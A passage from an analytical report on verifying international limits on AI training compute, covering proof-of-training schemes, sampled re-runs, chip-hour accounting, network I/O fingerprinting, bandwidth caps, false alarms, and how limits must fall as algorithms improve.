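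They also proposed that the owner derive the model's starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing a single item would change the whole order, so it would be very hard to fit a false dataset to a finished model. This also makes it harder to pass off a long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one stopped. But post-training starts from an existing model, so a rule that every run start from random weights can't apply to it, and an agreement would need a separate record of which earlier models each model was trained from.

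The memory test can't detect data that the owner omits from the transcript, because inspectors don't know which text to test. Rerunning the right segment would expose the omission, but inspectors could miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. This matters less for a limit on training compute than for rules about data, since an owner who wants to hide most of a run has to omit most of its data. A bigger gap is reinforcement learning, which developers now use extensively to train reasoning models. The model learns from its own attempts at tasks, so nobody can fix the order of the data in advance, and the defence based on hashes doesn't apply.

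*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a more complete system. It records a fingerprint of the model after every training step and replays a random 1% of the steps to check that they give the recorded result. In tests on models with up to 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer. The system caught almost every attempt to add, remove or substitute enough data to affect the model's behaviour. In the same experiments, the statistical test by Choi and colleagues didn't reliably detect added data, which confirms the weakness they had acknowledged.

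Liu and Sharma designed their system to make research results trustworthy, and enforcing a treaty would be a much harder task. The practical version depends on a disguised program that the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate, but a government with skilled hackers might do all three. The speed tests also covered training on only 100 million tokens (pieces of text). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, this comes to about 10^18 FLOP for the largest model, a millionth of MIRI's limit.

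*PoTS* (2025) also moves the checks into the training run, which would help with the deadline. But those checks are meant to detect hidden backdoors, and an owner can train for too long without adding one.

Zero-knowledge proofs use cryptography to let an owner prove a calculation correct without revealing the inputs. Shavit rejected them as too slow for large models, but they have since improved. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), developers can now combine the proofs for individual training steps into one certificate for a whole run. Speed remains a problem. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per step for a model with only 10 million parameters.

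Some proofs take less computation but show only that a finished model reaches a stated score on the auditor's examples. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses this kind of proof, so the auditor doesn't have to rerun any training. But a score doesn't show how many operations the developer used, so such a proof can't establish that a run stayed below a limit.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that the 2023 methods for verifying training data still need research before inspectors can use them. The sampling calculation has held up better. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, proposes using random samples to confirm where chips are and who owns them, which requires a register but no logs. To check the work done at declared sites, newer proposals such as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) would record the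 traffic entering and leaving a cluster, so inspectors don't have to trust the chips' own records.

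## Catching undeclared training at declared data centres

Shavit's inspectors would read logs from inside the chips. Other designs would use equipment outside the chips to test the owner's account of what a whole data centre did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, adapts the IAEA's framework. Its inspectors at a declared site would mainly check that the owner described the declared work truthfully and that no large undeclared workload ran on the same chips.

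An owner could cheat a little on each check by disguising half of a forbidden training run as lawful work and leaving the other half out of the records. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the amount of computing that matters overall.

They use "large" to mean thousands of advanced chips working for several months. Assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, as in the cautious estimate for hidden sites, 2,000 H100s would perform about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in three months, fifteen times the training limit in the Scher draft. Measurement error could hide smaller violations. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to account for a high fraction of the computing at each site but don't say how high. They mention 90% confidence once, as an example in a footnote.

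The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of computing, and its division between training and running models, among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. Baker and colleagues are more guarded, and expect that owners will be able to get around the technical methods until research on them has advanced substantially.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Baker and colleagues extend Shavit's method of re-running random segments of a training run to other kinds of work. Inspectors could re-run some of a chatbot's answers, or a stretch of a physics simulation, and compare the results with the owner's. They need to check all kinds of work because a cheater would probably declare a forbidden training run as something else.

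Inspectors would have to do this without learning the owner's secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) proposes installing narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre, verified by both sides, where such checks can run privately. Harack and colleagues think this is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspecting side supplies and guards the chips, and the owner controls what information leaves the building.

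Suppose inspectors re-run each declared job with probability q, the owner has falsified k jobs, and re-running a false job always exposes it. By the same reasoning as in Shavit's formula, the chance that they catch at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If inspectors re-run 1% of jobs, they have a 1% chance of catching a single false one. The chance of catching at least one is 63% if there are 100 false jobs and 90% if there are 230.

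A cheater has to falsify more jobs if the agreement requires owners to declare their computing in smaller units. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 H100-hours on the cautious assumption. If each declared job covers 1,000 chip-hours, the owner has to falsify about 280 jobs, and inspectors have a 90% chance of detection if they re-run 0.8% of all jobs. If each job covers 100,000 chip-hours, the owner has to falsify only three, and inspectors would have to re-run 54% for the same chance. Negotiators could therefore greatly reduce the checking needed by requiring declarations in small units.

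Baker and colleagues set no value for q. Naci Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) is slightly more specific. Cankaya expects checks to become statistically useful once inspectors can run hundreds to thousands of them in each audit period. But the number needed depends on how much secret training would be enough to matter, which Cankaya does not specify.

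The formula also assumes that the owner committed to the records before learning which jobs inspectors will pick. Re-running can't expose a job that the owner never declared, so inspectors also have to add up the chips' hours. Otherwise, an owner could claim that some chips were idle, or exaggerate how long a declared job took, and train a model in the spare time.

### Accounting for the chip-hours

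Compute accounting compares the chip-hours available at a site with those the verified work would have needed, and any excess is unexplained. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to make the comparison, all using sensors such as electricity meters on the servers.

The simplest method is to count the hours during which chips were active and check whether the declared work would account for them, assuming the owner ran it efficiently. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in thirty days. If inspectors assume 50% utilisation but an honest owner with inefficient code manages only 40%, the declared work explains only 80% of the hours, and the owner is wrongly suspected. If inspectors assume 40% and a cheater secretly achieves 50%, the declared work appears to explain all the hours, but a fifth of them were available for hidden work.

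Actual utilisation varies from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work and the hardware, so inspectors would need a separate estimate for each kind of job. Baker and colleagues prefer to assume high efficiency, which makes cheating harder but produces more false alarms. They suggest reducing false alarms by helping owners improve their software, but don't specify an acceptable false-alarm rate.

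Inspectors could instead estimate the number of operations from the power the chips draw, but the energy per operation changes with the type of work, the number format and the weather. When Meta trained Llama 3, training throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day. An error of 2% at a site with 100,000 H100s would hide the work of 2,000 chips, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in six days.

The third method compares power use over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think many such signals would be easy to fake, since a government might accept training that ran 20% slower in order to do so. They therefore suggest that inspectors read the owner's code once while recording the chips' power draw, and later check only that the power draw stays close to that baseline.

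The next table shows how quickly the unexplained part of a site could reach two training limits if the owner used all of it for one run.

| Share left unexplained | 10,000 H100s, 10^24 FLOP | 100,000 H100s, 10^24 FLOP | 100,000 H100s, 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 days | 14 hours | 59 days |
| 5% | 23 days | 2.3 days | 234 days |
| 1% | 117 days | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 0.1% | 3.2 years | 117 days | 32 years |

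The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* contains some of the few numerical goals for this kind of monitoring. It argues that monitoring would substantially slow training with today's algorithms if inspectors accounted for more than 95% of the computing, reduced the covert share of a site's output below 0.01%, or erased the chips' memory every few minutes.

The 95% goal comes from the essay's assumption that a government might hide about 5% of its chips at secret sites. If less than 5% of the computing at declared sites is unexplained, cheating there adds little to what the government could already do with its hidden chips. This is a sensible way to derive a goal, but the 5% is a guess, loosely supported by how well intelligence agencies have counted hidden weapons.

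The 5% goal also fits the essay's purpose of slowing the largest training projects. It would not enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP, because 5% of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents is a million chips, and that many undetected chips could easily exceed the limit. Inspectors enforcing a low limit would need a goal stated in chip-hours, because a fixed percentage allows ten times as much hidden computing at a site ten times as large.

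### Recording what enters and leaves

Inspectors can also watch a site's network connections. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed a device for this in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The device sits on every link between the data centre and the outside world. It sends inspectors only hashes of the traffic, while the owner stores the traffic itself. Inspectors can later pick some hashes and demand the matching data. The owner must then show, in a secure facility, that the declared work turns those inputs into those outputs.

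Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Glass splitters in the optical fibre give the owner a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the owner can confirm that it contains only correct hashes. The device also overwrites unused fields in the data packets and releases the packets on a fixed schedule, because the owner could otherwise hide messages in those fields or in the packets' timing.

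The design does not reveal the calculations inside the building, so an owner could still train a forbidden model there, but would have trouble getting it out. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that an owner might also do secret work inside and send out only a very short result. They rely on other checks, such as compute accounting, to catch this. The design also depends on guards and sensors to rule out radio transmitters and other unmonitored connections.

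Even the monitored links could leak data, because a chatbot's answers can vary slightly for innocent reasons and a cheater could hide information in that variation. Cankaya and colleagues cite a study that limited the leak to about 0.1 bits per token, out of a theoretical maximum of about 17, with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. At a site with 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to send a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is answering users and that the owner controls all the outputs.

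Their paper sets no maximum acceptable leak. If the site met the essay's goal of 0.01%, measured against the same 17 bits, sending out the model would take about four and a half months. A false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would also be a problem, because Cankaya's working paper envisages screening millions of workloads a day, which would produce hundreds of false alarms.

Nobody has yet tested the full device, though its parts have precedents. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as paying a few engineers for several months.

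Monitoring the connections between servers would reveal more about training, but they carry too much data to store. Baker and colleagues calculate that each monitoring device would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to record random samples or analyse the data as it passed. Researchers also haven't worked out how to prove from this traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program.

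### Caps on bandwidth

Inspectors could divide a data centre into small groups of chips, called pods, and restrict the connections between them. This would make large-scale training slow, so inspectors would need to know less about what the chips are doing. Chips training a model together exchange gradients, the corrections to the model's weights that they calculate from the data, which take up about as much space as the model itself. Chips running a finished model mainly receive questions and send answers, which are tiny by comparison.

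Scher and Thiergart work through an example in which pods of 128 H100s train or run Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. In ordinary training, each pod would send and receive about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. Running the model needs only about 85 kilobytes per second, 1.5 million times less.

A cheater would use methods that need less communication. Scher and Thiergart assume that such methods could make each exchange a hundred times smaller and a hundred times less frequent, which leaves 13.1 megabytes per second. They suggest a cap of one megabit (125 kilobytes) per second to make training across pods about 100 times slower. A thirty-day run would then take about eight years.

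This numerical goal is for delay and includes no detection probability. Scher and Thiergart call the figures illustrative. The figures leave out future training methods and some existing ones. Text also needs much less bandwidth than images or video. Loading the model into a pod through the cap would take about 75 days, so operators would need a faster connection periodically, perhaps every 48 hours. Inspectors would have to control when these connections open and watch for concealed radio links between pods.

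The cap does not prevent training inside a single pod. On the cautious assumption, 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in three months, though 10^26 would take 25 years. Pods of this size therefore suit the higher training limits. The limit in the Scher draft would require much smaller pods, which would make it less efficient to run large models lawfully.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* arrives at nearly the same cap, 100 kilobytes per second for a rack of about 100 H100-equivalents, by estimating what Google's users needed in late 2025. The essay adds the stricter standards described above because a cap alone might barely slow reinforcement learning, which consists mostly of running a model and so needs little communication.

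One of those standards, erasing memory every few minutes, looks hard to meet. Inspectors would have the chips fill their memory with random data, then ask for random pieces of it to confirm that no room was left for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that filling a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its solid-state drives would take hours. The essay originally said that no prototype had met any of its three standards. According to a later note, the outlook for the two other standards is better, and some prototypes are expected within months.

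### Does a mismatch prove cheating?

Shavit's inspectors would also face small differences between repeated runs, which arise because computers round their results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and AI chips split each calculation into many parts whose order can vary. This leads to what Cankaya, in a working paper published in June 2026, calls the "attribution problem". A mismatch could come from cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory, or a fault in the inspectors' software. If governments excuse mismatches as malfunctions, cheaters have less to fear, but if they treat each one as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse.

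Cankaya treats some failures as clearer than others. An owner who can't produce data that match a recorded hash fails the test outright. The parties have to investigate if the data match but the repeated calculation gives a different answer, or if the two sides' checking computers give different results.

In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader argued that exact repetition is unrealistic because all the software, including outside vendors' code, would have to behave identically each time, and any update could change its behaviour. Requiring this of everybody, in the reader's view, would slow lawful work and encourage owners to move that work to unmonitored chips.

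Cankaya replied that exact repetition is already normal when finished models are run under fixed conditions. The owner has to record details such as the hardware, the software versions and the number of requests processed together, but only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. Cankaya had tested this, and said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made the code for running its V4 model fully repeatable. The reader accepted this for running models but not for training them.

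The reader also pressed another commenter's objection about false alarms. Cankaya's argument for deterrence is that a cheater who wants to stay hidden must avoid being caught even once. That argument works only if an alarm means cheating. A cheater could keep the alarms it triggers within the normal rate of false alarms and wait for inspectors to get used to ignoring them. Cankaya had left the handling of alarms largely to politics, but the reader objected that "the false-positive rate is a number the detector itself produces".

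A site with 10,000 H100s runs 87,600 jobs of 1,000 chip-hours each in a year. Hiding a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280 false jobs, or 0.32% of the year's jobs. If honest jobs always repeated exactly, inspectors would need to re-run about 720 jobs to have a 90% chance of finding a false one.

Now suppose that 1% of honest jobs fail to match, roughly the error given for current prototypes in the essay on slowing training. In 720 re-runs, inspectors would expect about seven mismatches from an honest owner and nine or ten from the cheater, a difference that could easily be chance. To have a 90% chance of catching the cheater and a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest owner, they would need about 9,500 re-runs, thirteen times as many.

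Even this assumes that inspectors know the honest error rate precisely. If it varied between sites by a few tenths of a percentage point, re-running every job might not settle the matter. So the reader is right that the error rate limits what any investigation can establish. Cankaya's reply also matters, because bringing the error rate close to zero would remove most of the problem.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a way to check calculations that don't give exactly the same result when repeated. Inspectors would pick outputs at random and measure how well a permitted calculation predicts each one. The better the prediction, the less hidden information the output can contain. This would give inspectors a limit on how much information a cheater could smuggle out, instead of a test of whether two results match. Negotiators would have to decide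 what limit to accept.

Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings in increasingly severe steps. Governments could ask for an explanation, investigate further, demand more intrusive checks, have the cluster paused, and then impose partial penalties. Asking for an explanation is a small burden, so inspectors could tolerate many false alarms at that stage and require much stronger evidence before pausing a cluster.

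Training remains harder to verify. Cankaya suggests verifying the running of models first and auditing finished models until methods for training are ready. Until then, an agreement that forbids training above a limit would depend on audits that begin only after the model exists. The reader thought ambiguous findings would be hardest to resolve there.

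## Lowering the limits as algorithms improve

A fixed training limit protects less each year, because better methods and data let later models reach the same ability with less compute. The parties can lower the limit or try to stop the research that makes lowering it necessary. Either way, they need to know how fast the required compute is falling.

### Estimates of the yearly fall

MIRI's figure of threefold a year comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which compared how well language models of different ages predicted text and separated the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. Progress was uneven, and Scher and colleagues cite the study's estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, alone cut the required compute 7.2-fold. That is about two years of progress at the average rate, and they worry that another such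 invention could arrive with little warning.

When MIRI explained its limits, it noted that newer data pointed to a much faster fall. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues used scores on tests of ability to put the fall at about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Models soon answer nearly every question on any single test, so the researchers linked many tests statistically and placed all the models and tests on one scale. The method can score a model that has taken only some of the tests, as the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes. Test scores also reflect post-training, which errors in predicting text largely miss, so the two studies measure somewhat different things.

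The yearly rate of efficiency gains may also be changing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by reasoning models. These measures track ability over time regardless of the compute used, so they don't provide a new estimate of that rate.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the prediction errors of 13 base models (models before post-training) on its own code. Researchers at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the error fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) gives METR's range for the speed-up as four to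 ten times, and adds that measures of the models' overall ability showed no matching acceleration.

The sevenfold figure compares the slopes of two lines drawn against release dates. OpenAI may have used more compute for the later models as well as better methods, so the required compute isn't necessarily falling seven times as fast. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once, in which case the fast fall won't last. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers have since suggested that the mismatch with the other measures may arise because models differ in how much they gain from longer outputs.

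Negotiators have two values to use in their calculations, threefold and sixfold, and some reason to suspect the lower one is out of date.

### Frontier models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). That total includes post-training, according to a LessWrong discussion of the disclosure (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

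These models used less than a tenth of the compute allowed by the 10^27 FLOP caps in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan. They also fall below the threshold in the Californian and New York laws. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer that didn't limit its own pace might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any single run. If so, a cap of 10^27 might never stop anyone, and Aguirre's plan would depend on its liability and licensing rules.

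The disclosure also matters for hidden sites. A site with 10,000 H100s is about the smallest that satellites reliably detect. Under the cautious assumption used earlier, it could train such a model in under four months if its owner knew Anthropic's methods.

The LessWrong user who started the discussion called this really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. The user had in mind Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a slowdown agreed between the United States and China. Plan A would publish advances in algorithms, on the reasoning that monitors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model takes less compute than the planners assumed, a smaller hidden cluster could exploit the published methods. Another user concluded that the slowdown couldn't last as long.

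A third user replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the strongest may have used more than 10^26. This user thought the important question was how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. That is right, but nobody can give negotiators that figure. The statement doesn't give a yearly rate either, only an upper bound for most of one company's models in one year.

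Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that regulators of large developers use a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. Co-founder Sam McCandlish says that a threshold of 10^26 alone may miss capable models, and accepts that the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). Algorithmic progress would cancel out this tenfold cut in 2.1 years if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, or in 1.3 years if they became six times as efficient each year.

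A ban at 10^24 FLOP would delay developers for longer. If research kept making algorithms three times as efficient each year, a lawful developer would need 4.2 years to match a model that took 10^26 FLOP in 2026, or 2.6 years if the gain were sixfold. But MIRI wanted the ban to keep new models below DeepSeek-R1, and it wouldn't do so for long. With sixfold gains, a developer could match that model within the limit after about nine months, before the earliest date MIRI imagined for the agreement to take effect.

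### How fast the detection goal shrinks

To keep the same ability out of reach, the parties would have to lower the limit at the rate at which methods improve. If g is the factor by which the required compute falls each year, then:

limit after t years = starting limit ÷ g^t

The smallest cluster that inspectors must catch shrinks by the same factor, assuming a cheater is willing to wait as long as before. The table starts from a limit of 10^24 FLOP and, separately, from a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents.

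| Years | Limit at threefold (FLOP) | Limit at sixfold (FLOP) | Cluster at threefold | Cluster at sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 3,300 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1,100 | 280 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 370 | 46 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 7.7 × 10^20 | 120 | 8 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 41 | 1 |

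Suppose an agreement starts with a limit that only a cluster of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents could break in a useful time, which gives satellites a fair chance of finding a violator. If the limit then falls by a factor of g each year to keep pace with better algorithms, 16 chips will be enough to break it after log(10,000 ÷ 16) ÷ log(g) years. This is 5.9 years if the limit falls threefold each year and 3.6 years if it falls sixfold.

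Lowering the limit also requires more inspections and a lower reporting level. Shavit's method required about 1.5 million chip inspections a year for a limit of 10^24 FLOP. After one year, it would require 4.6 million if the limit fell by a factor of three, or 9.2 million if it fell by a factor of six, even if the world's stock of chips stopped growing. The Scher draft doesn't monitor runs below 10^22 FLOP, and the limit would reach that level after 4.2 years if it fell threefold each year, or 2.6 years if it fell sixfold.

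The later rows of the table are less reliable because some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a new design that might save 10% at 10^20 FLOP but make training four times as efficient at 10^25. If much of the measured progress mainly helps large runs, small clusters will become dangerous later than the formula implies. A lucky invention could also make them dangerous sooner.

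Faster chips also reduce the number of physical chips, the power and the money that a violation takes, though they don't change the limit in FLOP or the size of the cluster in H100-equivalents. Rahman estimates that computing per dollar grows 1.37-fold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, this would cut the price of a given ability about 4.1-fold a year, or 8.2-fold with a sixfold improvement. After three years, matching a training run that costs $1 million today would cost about $14,000 at the slower rate and $1,800 at the faster one.

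The power needed also falls. With the chips that Epoch AI expects at one American site in 2028, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 2.2 megawatts instead of 10. Two years of algorithmic progress would further cut the power needed for the same work to about 250 kilowatts if algorithms improve threefold a year, or 60 kilowatts if they improve sixfold a year, which is less than some shops use.

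### Who may lower the limit, and how often

Under Miotti and Wasil's proposed treaty, the parties would review the limit at least once a year. If they did so only yearly, the limit would be three or six times too high just before each review, unless they had set it that much lower to begin with. Heim and Koessler, writing about national regulation, suggest reviewing compute thresholds every few months. Over three months the required compute falls by a factor of about 1.3 or 1.6, so the limit could be set with a much smaller safety margin. Their reviews could raise a threshold as well as lower it.

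The Scher draft lets the head of the agreement's technical body immediately change the training limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts thirty days, during which the required compute would fall by a further 9% to 14%, and then lapses unless the Executive Council approves it. The council's initial members, the United States and China, each have a veto.

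This procedure can lower a limit quickly, but a government can restore the higher limit by withholding its approval for a month. The draft doesn't say whether the head of the technical body could then issue the same change again. The veto protects each country from a hostile bureaucracy, and neither country would be likely to sign without it. But deadlock favors looser control, because an unchanged limit becomes more permissive as algorithms improve.

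Whoever revises the limit also needs evidence of how far methods have improved. Under the Scher draft, inspectors would see the code and data for every run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and the technical body could test the resulting models. If a run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP produced a model as capable as one that had once taken 10^24, the case for cutting the limit to about a third would be fairly clear. This evidence would not include any better methods that a cheater used only in secret runs.

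A model's error in predicting text would be a convenient measure because developers can calculate it before post-training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on this error. Such a limit wouldn't need lowering as methods improved, because it tracks the result of training instead of the effort. Kaplan objects that the error doesn't capture what models gain from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index of ability and GPT-4.5 scored 137. A developer could also make the error look worse at almost no commercial cost, according to 机器之心's account of Kaplan's argument. A treaty body would therefore also need to test finished models, and neither the error nor these tests would help it search for a cluster it doesn't know about.

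### A timetable of cuts

None of these procedures commits the parties to lowering a limit by a set amount on a set date. The Scher draft's articles on setting and changing the limits contain no timetable. The draft relies on a low initial limit to provide a buffer and on research restrictions to preserve it. Finke's steps are conditional and raise the limits, because they are meant to end an agreement.

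A timetable could simply divide the limit by three every January. This would reverse the effect of the veto, because the lower limit would take effect unless both governments agreed to stop it. The parties would also avoid a yearly negotiation in which each had commercial reasons to delay. The European Commission has a duty to keep its threshold up to date but has hesitated over a new figure, which suggests how slow such decisions can be.

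But to write the timetable, the drafters would have to assume that they knew g and that it would stay roughly constant. If they planned for threefold improvement a year and the true rate was sixfold, the limit would be eight times too high after three years. If they made the opposite mistake, it would be eight times too low, and developers would needlessly lose lawful uses. MIRI argues that setting a limit too high is the worse error. If so, the drafters should plan for the faster rate and let the parties agree to slow down. The starting limit must also be safe, because dividing an unsafe limit by the right factor each year keeps it equally unsafe.

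No timetable for lowering the limit can run indefinitely either. If the Scher draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents for monitored clusters were lowered threefold each year, it would fall to about five after one year and two after two years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try. Lowering the limit can therefore work for only some years, and how many depends on how small a cluster inspectors can find.

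### Restricting the research instead

The alternative is to keep g close to one. The Scher draft restricts research that would significantly improve the training of general-purpose AI or sharply reduce the compute it takes. The restrictions also cover methods for training across many unmonitored sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips, so they address both causes of the shrinking cluster. A division of the technical body would class each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled, meaning that governments monitor it. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue.

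Partly effective restrictions would still gain time. Rahman assumes that methods would improve by 50% a year under the draft. At that rate, the size of a dangerous cluster would take about 16 years to fall from 10,000 H100-equivalents to 16, compared with 5.9 years if methods improved threefold each year. MIRI wants an agreement that could last for decades if necessary. For the same decline to take 30 years, the restrictions would have to hold improvement to about 24% a year.

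Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their draft would forbid governments to fund, teach or publish prohibited work, and it would mean giving up chips that use less electricity along with chips that train larger models. They cite as a precedent the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment it is created, even by someone at a private company. Whether this is constitutional remains unresolved. The draft would apply similar controls to a field in which companies and universities have published freely for years. Scher and colleagues also concede that governments could abuse the power to track researchers.

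Verifying the restrictions on research is harder than counting chips because developing an idea doesn't require a large, visible facility. Scher and colleagues rely mainly on the small number of people able to do the work, which they estimate at thousands or tens of thousands. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and use ordinary intelligence gathering. Inspectors would also check that every monitored training run used only techniques on an approved list. A new technique in a declared run would show that somebody had done forbidden research, but a careful cheater would use it only in a hidden run.

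Small experiments would be especially hard to catch. Sixteen unmonitored H100s can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week, and a researcher can try many ideas with less. If Davidson is right that many improvements show their value only in large runs, a cheater would need more computing to learn anything useful. Kaplan likewise thinks compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Accounting for chips would then help enforce the research restrictions, which would in turn keep the accounting worthwhile.

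In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Dean and Larsen propose controlling research directly through computing. AI companies would log all their computing and limit the share that goes to improving capabilities, which falls from 66% to 20% in their example. Dean and Larsen judge that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That might be good enough to slow an industry, but a company with a million H100-equivalents could hide 60,000 of them within a 6% error, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in under five hours.

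Somebody also has to decide what counts as capabilities research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) observe that the simplest robust definition would include everything an AI company does. They propose a narrower one so that companies can still use computing for safety work and for serving customers, but they would rather restrict some harmless work than let harmful work through. They treat activities that need little computing as negligible. That suits a rule about how companies divide their chips, but a treaty against better algorithms would also have to account for good ideas tested with little computing.

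The small number of capable researchers may not remain an advantage. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, according to IT之家. MIRI warned that verifying the restrictions would become harder if AI systems able to do such research spread widely, because inspectors would have to examine what people ask existing models to do, as well as whether anyone is training new ones. Scher and colleagues think the use of existing models is much harder to verify, though they say it's unclear how difficult it would be. In 2025, they wrote that existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough for this to matter.

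## Why proposals seldom state a detection probability

A detection goal has to specify how likely monitoring must be to catch a violation and how often it may raise a false alarm. Shavit chose a 90% detection probability for his sampling of known chips. For hidden sites, where an agreement with a low limit is most likely to fail, most proposals describe their confidence in words instead of giving a probability.

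### Words in place of numbers

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who work alongside staff at laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the hardware. According to the article, this should make unapproved training "extremely difficult" to conduct unnoticed, like taking off from a runway without the air-traffic controller seeing. Other works use similar phrases.

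| Work | Wording | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Frontiers | "extremely difficult" | Training without approval where inspectors work on site |
| MIRI | "highly unlikely" | An evader keeping a distributed training operation secret |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | "high confidence" | Preventing violations at monitored sites |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | "mostly detectable" | Sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents that nobody is hiding |
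| Scher and Thiergart | "likely feasible" | Verifying many kinds of AI agreement |
| Harack and colleagues | "No" today, "yes" after five years of serious effort | Verifying rules on computing in data centres |
| Baker and colleagues | "unclear effectiveness" | Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence |

None of these phrases has an agreed meaning. One reader may take "highly unlikely" to mean that one evader in five would stay hidden, and another that one in a hundred would. MIRI's phrase refers to several measures used together. Rahman's study, also written at MIRI, rated no single measure above medium against a state, so MIRI's claim is easier to believe for a private group than for a state.

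Describing effectiveness in words rather than numbers also makes disagreements hard to interpret. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. The two groups may disagree about how often insiders talk, or they may have the same rate in mind and describe it differently.

The few numbers that proposals give mostly measure something other than the probability of detection. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The other 1.5% probably wouldn't be random, because the hardest chips to find are those someone has hidden on purpose. Inspectors could therefore locate 98.5% of the world's chips and still have little chance of finding the one site that matters. At the end of 2025, 1.5% of the world's stock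 would have been about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The project calls its modelling of covert programmes a best guess, and says in *Additional research for Plan A* that many of its team members had different intuitions about them.

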